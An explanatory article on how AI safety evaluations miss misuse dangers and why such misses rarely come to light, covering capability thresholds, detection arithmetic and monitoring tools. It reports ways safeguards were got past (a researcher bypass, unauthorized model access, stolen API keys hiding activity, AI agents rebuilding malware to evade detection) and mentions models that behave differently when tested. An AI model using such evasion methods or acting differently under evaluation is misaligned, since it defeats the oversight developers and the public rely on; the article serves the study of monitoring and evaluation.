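# Undetected AI misuse and the evaluation errors it hides

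## What it means for a safety evaluation to miss a danger

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against its developer's wishes. A scammer may have a chatbot write messages to victims, and a hacker may use one to break into a power company's network. The companies behind the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, therefore test new models before release to find out how much a model could help someone planning serious harm, and whether its protections would stop that person.

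A safety evaluation can report a danger that does not exist or miss one that does. Customers complain when a false alarm blocks their legitimate work, but the first people to discover a missed danger may be those who exploit it, and they have good reason to keep it secret.

### From test result to release

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests, usually before release, whether a model could materially help someone cause serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind conducts these evaluations. Staff identify plausible ways an attacker could do severe harm with a model's help, then test the model on proxy tasks for the abilities the attacker would need. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which such misuse could occur, and the developer ties it to a score on the tasks. If the model scores lower,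 the developer can argue that it needs no special protection.

A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards, which are measures to stop people from misusing it. Developers restrict access, ban accounts, run classifiers (automated systems that label requests or answers as harmful or harmless), and train the model to refuse harmful requests. A "red team" then tries to get past these safeguards, as an attacker would.

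Evaluators are trying to measure uplift, which is how much more harm a person could do with the model than with other available means, such as textbooks and search engines. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) applies the word to past operations, comparing the harm done with AI to the harm that would have been done without it. Evaluators have to estimate the same difference before any operation takes place.

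On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), which reports test results for one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Their November successors, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), keep this arrangement. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

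The model's CB-1 scores were mostly high. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 in two long exercises on acquiring a virus, where Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable ability. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. It did poorly on a third test, in which it had to design DNA fragments that get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order, and met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, and treated it as crossed.

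The CB-2 assessment relied much more on opinion. Experts worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights, of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median was 2, which meant that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemists, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", because it had few original ideas, judged strategy badly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

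Anthropic chose its protections based on these findings. In response to the CB-1 decision, it added real-time classifiers, a bounty program that pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, and security against theft of the model. With these protections in place, it rated the remaining risk of catastrophe in that category as low but not negligible. It also kept wider restrictions on biology research with both medical and military uses, although it had judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold, even the highest one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it reported was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026).

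The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, agreed that the November model had not reached CB-2. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he also asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, the procedure makes it hard for anyone to say later that the evaluation was wrong.

### Misses and false alarms

An evaluation miss, or false negative, occurs when evaluators judge a danger absent or contained when it is not. If they judge a danger present when it is not, they have raised a false alarm, or false positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators examine 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous.

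| | Danger really there | No such danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators warn | 15 correct warnings | 8 false alarms | 23 |
| Evaluators reassure | 5 evaluation misses | 72 correct reassurances | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The evaluators missed 5 of the 20 dangerous models (25%), which means 5 of their 77 reassurances (about 6.5%) were wrong. Both percentages describe the same five models, so a reader who sees one of them needs to know which it is. The larger problem is that the evaluators can't calculate either percentage, because their records contain only the 23 warnings and the 77 reassurances. Those records would look the same if 30 of the 77 models had been dangerous instead of 5.

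A developer can miss fewer dangers by acting on weaker evidence, but it will also raise more false alarms. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This was a precaution rather than a false alarm, because OpenAI did not assert the danger. But if the danger was not there, the safeguards burdened users as much as a false alarm would have.

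Safeguards also make both kinds of error on single requests. Testers can count these errors because they write the requests and know the right response to each. The biosecurity group SecureBio did this for an OpenAI model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones.

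Outside the laboratory, it is easier to detect when a system blocks a harmless question than when it answers a dangerous one. A scientist whose harmless question the system blocks knows it at once, but someone who gets an answer that the system should have withheld is unlikely to report it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce errors of the first kind.

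### Three kinds of miss

The model may be able to do more than the tests showed. This under-measured capability arises because a success proves that the model can do a task, but a failure proves only that these testers did not get it to do the task in the time they had. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly describes most AI risk evaluations as tending to underestimate the worst case.

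This could have happened at several points in the tests of Mythos 5.1. The experts worked mostly with an earlier version that Anthropic had modified to stop it from refusing requests, and even that version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic doubts that this changed the conclusions. In an exercise on designing RNA sequences, the model had two hours of tool use and a budget of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It still beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, but a state laboratory would not stop after two hours. Anthropic calls getting the most scientific help out of a model "a challenging and error-prone process", even for experienced researchers.

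Outside evaluators often face more obstacles. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point to limited access to the model, limited information and little time, and argue that more access would reduce false negatives. A test can also become too easy to detect further improvement. Anthropic said it was less confident than before about an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Those tests measured skill at AI research, but any test with a ceiling has the same problem. Some models can also now tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*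 (2026).

Overrating safeguards is a separate failure, in which the developer knows that the model is capable but wrongly believes that its protections contain the danger. Shah and colleagues call it naive to assume that if a developer's own staff cannot get the model to do harm, an outsider cannot either, since an attacker may put in far more effort than the staff did. They recommend giving the red team extra advantages to make up for that difference.

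Anthropic has since measured how much the effort put into an attack matters. Between April and September 2026, it paid outsiders to attack the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. It then ran an automated attacker on the same 8 questions and 3 generations of classifier, 24 pairings in all. Anthropic reports that it beat the best human entry in 23 pairings and matched it in the other, taking one or two days where the bounties had run for weeks or months. Judging the classifiers by the human entries alone would have overstated their strength.

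A safeguard that works well can also be switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. No test of the classifiers' accuracy would have shown that they were off.

The remaining possibility is that nobody tested for that kind of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 0% on the search for unknown risks, because it mentioned no procedure for finding new kinds of danger before release. Under the same framework, the developer lists a danger only if it can measure it, among other conditions. This is sensible for running tests, but it keeps a harm off the list until someone devises a way to measure it. Untested harms may also come from combinations of familiar things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*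 (2026) warns of assessments that test components one at a time when the dangerous behaviour emerges only from combining them, and of models that gain stronger tools or different users after the assessment.

The same work mentions cases where a developer overrides accurate results for other reasons. This may do just as much damage, but it is a bad decision rather than an evaluation miss, because the evaluators were right.

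### Why the world seldom corrects the evaluator

Better testing can expose some misses, as Anthropic's automated attacker did, but a second test is still a stand-in for real use. A person who used the model to do what the evaluators had judged out of reach would settle that they had under-measured its capability. To settle that they had over-rated its safeguards, a harmful request would have to get through and someone would have to recognise it afterwards as harmful. If a harm was never tested for, there is no old test to repeat, so someone has to notice the damage before anyone looks for its cause.

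An evaluator who is too quick to judge a model safe doesn't get the feedback that a bank gets when it lends too freely. Each loan has a named borrower and a due date, and missed payments show up in the bank's own books, so after a few years the bank can compare its predictions with the outcomes and correct its formula. If a conversation with a chatbot leads to harm, the harm happens somewhere else, perhaps a year later, and the person who causes it hides both the act and the tools. The police may solve the case without asking whether the culprit used AI. Even a full confession would not settle whether he could have managed without it, so the uplift would remain unknown.

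Banks never learn whether the applicants they turned away would have repaid. Similarly, when a developer tightly restricts a model and no harm follows, evaluators never learn whether the restrictions prevented harm or the model wasn't dangerous to begin with.

A low number of detected misuse cases is hard to interpret. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers nine months and includes only one case involving a Fable or Mythos model, which was illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). That record could mean that the safeguards worked, or that some people got past them without anyone noticing.

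### Two hard cases

If evaluators clear a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon, they have missed a danger, even if no one ever misuses the model. They made a claim about what the model could do for someone, and the claim was false. Similarly, an inspector who passes a cracked bridge has made a mistake even if no heavy lorry ever crosses it. Under this definition, some misses will leave no trace, so a count of harmful incidents cannot serve as a count of misses. Defining a miss by its outcome would be worse, because the same evaluation of the same model would then be right or wrong depending on who used the model.

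The other case is an innocent-looking answer that completes a harmful project. One criminal in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys programmers had left there. Security researchers run similar searches for honest reasons. Another attacker in the report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Suppose someone like this asks a model only why a script keeps crashing on large files, and the answer gets the operation running.

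Asking a model to fix a crashing script for a criminal operation is misuse, because misuse is defined by what the user intends and not by how the request reads. The classifier that allowed the request labelled it correctly, since the text contained nothing harmful. Whether the safety evaluation also missed a danger depends on how much the model added to what the criminals could get elsewhere. If a programming forum would have supplied the same fix in ten minutes, the model added almost nothing, and a finding that it gives criminals no material help still holds. If the fix was the one thing the operation lacked and could not get elsewhere, the finding was wrong. Evaluators therefore have to judge help over a whole project. Anthropic says this is why, in biology and chemistry, it prefers to study long, multi-step tasks over single questions and answers. In real use, however, the developer may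 see only the question about the crashing script.

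## How a missed danger comes to light, and what a low count implies

Real use exposes an evaluation miss only if someone detects a case of misuse, connects it to the model, publishes it, and compares it with what the evaluators concluded. Either the developer finds the misuse on its own service, or outsiders find the damage and trace it back to the model.

### The two routes

On the developer's route, monitoring systems have to flag the activity, and then staff have to work out what the user was doing. The investigation can fail even when the flag was right. Several attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report used stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model, so their activity appeared under the name of the key's owner. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A hacktivist ran an entire month-long campaign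 on stolen keys, with the activity mixed in with the owners' traffic. An analyst who saw a strange request from such an account might reasonably conclude that a paying customer was testing its own security.

People outside the developer can discover missed misuse by starting from the harm. A victim, a bank or the police has to notice the harm, someone has to recognise that the culprit used AI, and someone has to work out which model it was. Outsiders don't need the developer's records to begin, but at first they usually have no reason to think AI was involved.

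Neither route is enough to correct an evaluation. A developer may ban a user without telling anyone. Laws can force some disclosure, but *Deviant Machines*, a 2026 paper about misconduct by AI systems themselves, treats them as only a partial remedy. The paper notes that California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even after a case is published, the old evaluation stays uncorrected until someone goes back and checks whether it had ruled out that kind of misuse.

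Nobody has measured how often each step succeeds, so the figures below are invented. They assume that each miss leads to one case of misuse, and each figure is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier steps on its route have succeeded. Suppose monitoring flags the misuse with probability 0.3, and staff then investigate and understand it with probability 0.5. The developer's route succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Suppose also that someone notices the harm (0.6), recognises the use of AI (0.2) and names the model (0.4). The outside route succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.048. The chance that at least one route succeeds is one minus the chance that both fail:

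1 − (1 − 0.15)(1 − 0.048) = 0.19

If half of the cases found are published, and 40% of the published ones are compared with the evaluation, about 4 misses in 100 surface (0.19 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.038). Of the other 96, about 81 are not found by either route, 9 or 10 are found but not published, and about 6 are published but not compared with the evaluation.

To find out which step matters most, one can make each of them perfect in turn and leave the others alone.

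| Step | Invented chance of success | Misses surfacing per 100 if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring flags the misuse | 0.3 | 10.5 |
| Staff investigate and understand it | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Someone notices the harm | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Someone recognises the use of AI | 0.2 | 7.1 |
| Someone names the model | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Someone publishes the case | 0.5 | 7.6 |
| Someone compares it with the evaluation | 0.4 | 9.5 |

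Perfect flagging helps most, because flagging often fails and it supplies cases to the stronger route. Perfect comparison helps almost as much, and comparison is probably the easiest step to improve, since it requires no new investigation. Noticing more of the harm hardly helps, because most of the cases it adds stop at the next step, where someone has to suspect AI. Publication and comparison also limit the total, so only 20 misses in 100 would surface even if the developer and outsiders together caught every case.

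This ranking depends on the starting figures. People can download an open-weight model and run it privately, which removes the developer's route. If the other figures stayed the same, about 1 miss in 100 would then come to light. Improving the recognition of AI use would help most in that case, and perfect recognition would raise the number to nearly 5 in 100.

A miss that many people exploit has more chances to come out. With ten separate cases instead of one, the chance that somebody detects at least one rises from 19% to 88%. But a developer that has decided not to publish, or has nobody assigned to revisit old evaluations, will probably treat all ten cases the same way. If so, about 18 misses in 100 surface, still under the ceiling of 20.

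### Who gets caught

The formula for combining the routes assumes they are independent, meaning that a case that escapes one is no more likely to escape the other. But the same habits help people avoid detection by both. Someone who works through stolen accounts is probably also careful about what they leave on a victim's computers.

This has little effect on the total. In the worst case, outsiders would find only cases the developer had already found, so the combined chance would be 0.15 instead of 0.19, and 3 misses in 100 would surface instead of 4. It has a much larger effect on which kinds of people the developer and outsiders find.

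Suppose there are 80 careless misusers and 20 careful ones, and that 40% of the careless and 2% of the careful get caught. On average, that means catching 32 careless misusers and 0.4 careful ones. Careful misusers are 20% of all misusers but only about 1% of those caught. The overall detection rate of about 32% describes neither group. Someone who studied only the caught cases would think that careful misusers barely exist.

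For example, Lee and Holt (2020), in *Assessing the Factors Associated With the Detection of Juvenile Hacking Behaviors*, analyzed a survey of 51,059 pupils in 30 countries, conducted between 2005 and 2007. Of these, 3,733 said they had used a computer for hacking, and 943 of the hackers (25%) said that someone had found out the last time they did it. Compared with pupils who reported no hacking, the undetected hackers were more likely to have a home computer and a mobile phone, and their parents supervised them less. The detected hackers did not clearly differ from non-hackers in any of these ways, but they were more likely to live in small towns.

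A researcher who had only the 943 detected hackers would conclude that parental supervision has nothing to do with hacking and that pupils in small towns are more likely to hack. Among the 2,790 undetected hackers, supervision mattered and town size did not clearly matter. The parallel with AI misuse is loose, because the pupils decided what counted as hacking and those who were detected may simply have been caught by their parents. But the survey included answers from hackers who were never caught, which an AI developer doesn't have.

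The cases in Anthropic's report fit the pattern only in part. One criminal had left the address of a working server exposed, along with several access codes for the chat channels that received the stolen data, which is the sort of mistake one would expect in a record full of careless people. But the report also describes an operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. So skilled groups do get caught, but we can't tell from one such case whether Anthropic catches half of them or one in fifty.

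AI may also make it easier for attackers to avoid detection. The Russian operators had AI agents check whether security products were detecting their malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. Staying ahead of defenders used to take time and skill, so this makes the outside route less likely to expose misuse.

### What ten cases can mean

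The number of detected cases equals the total number of cases multiplied by the detection rate. If a developer knows of 10 cases, there may have been 20, of which it detected 50%, or 1,000, of which it detected 1%. The count is almost no help in telling these possibilities apart, because the chance of detecting exactly 10 cases is about 18% in the first situation and 13% in the second. Choosing between them requires separate information about the detection rate, and several methods can estimate either that rate or the total.

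Incomplete detection can also distort trends. Suppose misuse falls from 100 cases to 75 while a developer doubles its detection rate from 10% to 20%. Detected cases rise from 10 to 15, so a headline could report a 50% increase in misuse when it actually fell by 25%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for use in insurance, warns that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that their criteria for detecting and reporting can change over time. In incident databases built from press reports, public attention to AI pushes the counts up, while incidents that have become routine may get less coverage. According to the paper, underreporting is probably by far the larger effect.

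Outsiders often don't even know how many cases have been detected. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects.

A count gives only a minimum, and that minimum tends to rise when someone looks again. *Deviant Machines* lists examples from incidents involving AI systems' own behaviour. Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. In another investigation, the AI company Hugging Face ran an automated scan that found only a quarter of the secrets it later recovered by copying the attacker's decoding method. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects public posts about AI systems behaving deceptively, concludes that the true rate is "almost certainly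 higher" than its data suggest, but that nobody can work out how much higher without the developers' internal monitoring data. Neither work is about malicious users, whose misuse should, if anything, be harder to count because the people who know about it are trying to hide it.

### When the count is zero

A count of zero is still evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. Imagine 100 models that evaluators have cleared, and suppose that in 20 of them they missed a danger. Suppose also that a miss has an 80% chance of leaving no known case of misuse, which is close to the 81% that escaped both routes in the invented example. Then 16 of the 20 misses produce no known case. The 80 models without a miss produce none either. That makes 96 models with a clean record, and 16 of them hide a miss:

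(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.17

The clean record has lowered the chance of a miss from 20% to 17%. If detection were better, so that a miss had only a 10% chance of leaving no known case, 2 of the 82 clean records would be misses, and the chance of a miss would fall to about 2%. A count of zero known cases can therefore be almost worthless or close to conclusive as evidence, depending on how likely a real miss was to be detected.

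A lack of AI misuse cases can't be evidence that criminals are hiding well. In 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, made a similar mistake when he argued that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign, because a hidden "Fifth Column" might be biding its time. An essay on Read the Sequences explains the error. A hidden group might well have held back, but the absence of sabotage was even more likely if there was no such group, so it had to count against the theory, if only slightly. A count of zero can, however, reasonably lower one's opinion of the monitoring. If a service with hundreds of millions of users reported no scammers at all, most people would sooner doubt its detection than believe that all its users were honest.

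Kaur (2026) applies the same logic to safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose evaluators send a model 520 harmful prompts and get no harmful answers. They want to know whether the model gives harmful answers at one rate or at half that rate. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it is only 1.3 times as likely. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even a model with the higher rate would usually pass.

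Kaur also uses the statistical "rule of three". If an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. For the 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%. The rule applies only when the outcome of every trial is known. If a developer finds no misuse in a million conversations, the limit is 3 in a million only if the developer would have detected every case. If it detects only 1% of misuse, the limit is a hundred times higher, at 3 in 10,000. A reader's comment on a blog post by Cook (2011) makes the same point with an example from astronomy. The first planets that astronomers found around other stars were all huge, but nobody concluded that small ones were rare, because the instruments of the time could detect only large ones.

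Kaur recommends adding a positive control to tests, in which evaluators run the procedure on a model they know has the dangerous ability and record how often the ability shows up. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result of this check, and that without it "a null result cannot be weighed at all". The equivalent for misuse would be to measure how often monitoring catches known cases of misuse.

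### Anthropic's statement about Fable and Mythos

This reasoning applies to an actual count of zero in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the section on hacking, Anthropic says that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos" and that all the cases involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It attributes this to safeguards that greatly reduce the ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

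A good deal of evidence supports that explanation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch. It set the classifiers with a wider safety margin than for any earlier model, deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

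Anthropic can also monitor these models more closely than its others. It keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, which CMOtech UK says should help it detect attacks spread across several requests. The rule applies even to customers whose earlier contracts promised zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers. Better detection makes a count of zero stronger evidence that no misuse occurred. The one distillation case Anthropic found on these models also suggests that it was monitoring them.

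There was little time for misuse to happen and be discovered. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1, so the public had it for a little over nine weeks of the nine months the report covers. Mythos models went only to selected organisations. The versions Anthropic released on September 1 came too late for the report.

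Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that Anthropic overrated Fable's cyber safeguards, and that such a failure would have a 60% chance of producing a known case within a year, which would be a high detection rate. If that chance is spread evenly over the year, only about 10% of failures would produce a known case in the first nine weeks. Nine weeks without a known case would then lower the chance of a failure from 20% to 18%, while a full year without one would lower it to 9%. A delay between the misuse and its discovery would weaken the nine-week result further.

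Attackers may also have had less reason to use Fable. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz mentions its relatively low adoption rate, and fewer users would mean fewer people misusing it. The attackers in the September report also did serious damage with the older models. But at least one criminal group wanted a better model badly enough to try more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed, according to Anthropic. Lack of interest is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

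Rerouting blocked requests also complicates the count. An attacker blocked on Fable gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead and may continue there. In that case the safeguard has worked as intended, and the malicious activity analysts later find is on Opus.

Twice during those months, people got past Anthropic's controls in ways that did not become cases of malicious hacking. Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Fable and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic judged the bypass minor, because weaker models could do the same things, and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time. The bypass came to light because the researchers wrote a report about it, which a criminal would not have done.

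In April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed that a small group had been using Mythos without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the group did not use it for cybersecurity. The episode therefore does not contradict the September statement, but it shows that a few people could regularly use even a tightly restricted model without approval.

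Anthropic's count of zero is fairly good evidence that careless criminals were not using Fable for hacking in large numbers, since some of them would probably have been caught. It is only weak evidence that a handful of careful criminals were not doing so.

### Would a large harm stay hidden?

One might object that this matters only for small harms. On this view, if evaluators had missed something truly dangerous, it would have led to a large harm, which people would have noticed and investigators would have traced to its cause. Since nobody has traced a catastrophe to a model that evaluators had cleared, they can't have missed anything serious.

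A serious miss may not lead to a large harm within a few years, because a model may be able to help with something terrible before anyone who wants to do it has tried. A large harm may also consist of many small losses. If a scam takes $500 from each of 100,000 people, the total damage is $50 million, but each victim sees only their own $500 loss, and many will be too embarrassed to report it.

People tend to notice large harms such as explosions and epidemics, but they are much less likely to notice spying, which is meant to go undetected. When the Russian group in Anthropic's report took over WhatsApp accounts, it suppressed read receipts so that the owners wouldn't see that someone was copying their conversations in bulk. Its malware was designed to freeze security updates on the victims' machines. The group also broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more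 than 300,000 national identity records. This was a large harm by most standards, but the people in those records would not have noticed the theft when it happened.

The objection is weakest where it assumes that investigators will find the cause of a harm. Kaur mentions thalidomide as a drug whose early approval rested on too little evidence of safety, but it also shows that a harm can be obvious before its cause is known. Doctors saw babies born with malformed limbs for several years before anyone connected the injuries to a sedative the mothers had taken.

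Extortion is an even clearer case, because the criminals announce the harm themselves. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay. But a company can't tell from a ransom demand whether a person or a model wrote the attack scripts. Anthropic could describe the role of AI in these operations because it could see how the attackers used Claude. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer could have seen how they used it.

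The earlier arithmetic gives the same result. Even if someone notices every harm, the outside route succeeds only 8% of the time, because someone must also recognise the use of AI (probability 0.2) and name the model (0.4).

The objection does hold for a sudden disaster that kills many people. Governments would investigate it for years, seize computers and question AI companies. Suppose someone always notices the harm, investigators recognise the use of AI 80% of the time, and they then name the model 80% of the time. If publication and comparison each succeed 90% of the time, about 52 misses in 100 would surface instead of 4. Because no such finding has surfaced, it is reasonable to infer that AI-assisted disasters of this kind have probably not happened.

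It is much harder to infer from a lack of catastrophes that no model could have helped to cause one. Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and most who try will fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that evaluators have missed such a danger and that, if they have, the chance that someone exploits it successfully in a given year is 2%. A year without a catastrophe would then lower the chance of a miss only to 19.7%, even if investigators could trace every catastrophe to its cause.

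## What developers can see of misuse on their own services

A developer investigates a user only after a system or a person flags them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: automated detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, intelligence partners, and public information. The automated tools have to do most of the searching because no staff could read all the traffic on a service with millions of users.

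### Checking single messages

The most basic tool is a classifier, which scores a user's message, the model's answer or both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) says the company's classifiers may check an answer before or after the user receives it. Checking beforehand can prevent the harm, but the check has to be fast, and each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. There is time for a slower, more careful check afterwards, though it can't stop the user from getting the answer.

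Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, measured how well such tools work. They compared five purpose-built detectors with six general-purpose AI models, which they asked whether a request was harmful. Their test, BELLS, sorts requests by how harmful they are (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether they are worded plainly or as jailbreaks, which are meant to get past a model's protections. The researchers started with 990 plain requests, and used three families of jailbreak technique to turn plain requests into more than 5,000 jailbreaks. The harmful requests cover 11 categories, including fraud, hacking and weapons of mass destruction.

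| System | Type | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General model | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | Purpose-built | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | Purpose-built | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
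| LLM Guard | Purpose-built | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | Purpose-built | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

(The paper's own summary table has the headings of the two "caught" columns swapped, as its results for each category of harm make clear.)

LLM Guard caught four in five disguised harmful requests but almost none of the plain ones. It was detecting the style of a jailbreak, so a direct question about building a bomb got through. It flagged no harmless requests, but that means little because it flagged almost nothing that wasn't disguised. NeMo, the best of the purpose-built tools, is built on a general model, GPT-3.5. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse requires a general understanding of language.

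They also found that models often answer a request even though, when asked separately, they classify it as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to 30% of cases and Mistral Large in more than half. A separate classifier can therefore catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

GPT-4's first place deserves some caution because GPT-4 also did the first round of labelling, although the researchers kept a separate set of requests for testing it and two human experts reviewed the labels. All the models tested are now several generations old. More importantly, BELLS uses single messages whose harm is mostly visible in the text, and Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the big developers' in-house monitoring systems. They wrote in 2025 that no public evaluation of those systems existed. Two tests from 2026 cover parts of them. SecureBio ran its prompts on an OpenAI model, and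 Anthropic ran automated attacks on its own classifiers. Both tests concern biology, and neither measures whether a developer would notice an operation that runs for weeks.

### Signals from inside the model

Developers can also look at what happens inside the model while it reads a request. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. Researchers can fit a small formula, called a probe, to these numbers. They collect activations from requests already labelled harmful or harmless, then adjust a weight for each number until the weighted sum separates the two groups. On live traffic, the probe flags a request if the sum passes a threshold.

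A probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds very little computation. It may also catch a harmful request in unfamiliar wording, as long as the activations still reflect the meaning. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic has expanded its probes to cover behaviour it found among high-risk hackers. But if nothing in a conversation shows that a database is stolen, the activations probably won't show it either.

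### From messages to accounts

When misuse is rare, even a good detector's flags are mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has a million accounts that each send 200 requests, and that 100 of those accounts each send 40 harmful requests among their 200. If the detector were as accurate as GPT-4 was on BELLS, it would catch 87% of harmful requests and flag 1.5% of harmless ones. It would correctly flag about 3,500 requests and wrongly flag about 3 million, so only about one flag in 860 would be right.

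Counting flags per account would work much better than raising the threshold, which would let more misuse through. An innocent account would collect 3 flags on average, and a misuser's account about 37. If staff looked only at accounts with at least 10 flags, they would find practically all 100 misusers along with about 1,000 innocent users, so about one in eleven of the accounts they reviewed would belong to a misuser.

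Similarly, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", partly to avoid disrupting everyday users.

False alarms do not fall at random, although the arithmetic assumes they do. They are concentrated among people whose honest work resembles an attack, such as testers whom companies hire to break into their own systems. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic now handles the riskier requests of this kind through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders continue their work. By contrast, a misuser whose requests all look harmless gets no more flags than anyone else.

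Misusers may also have several accounts, so developers look for accounts with shared infrastructure and similar behaviour. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes one person in Bangladesh who produced fake news through 29 accounts. It also describes a small Russian group that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, and eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work. An analyst who opened one at random would probably have seen nothing wrong. Linking accounts can also lead developers to suspect people who merely share an office or an internet connection with a misuser.

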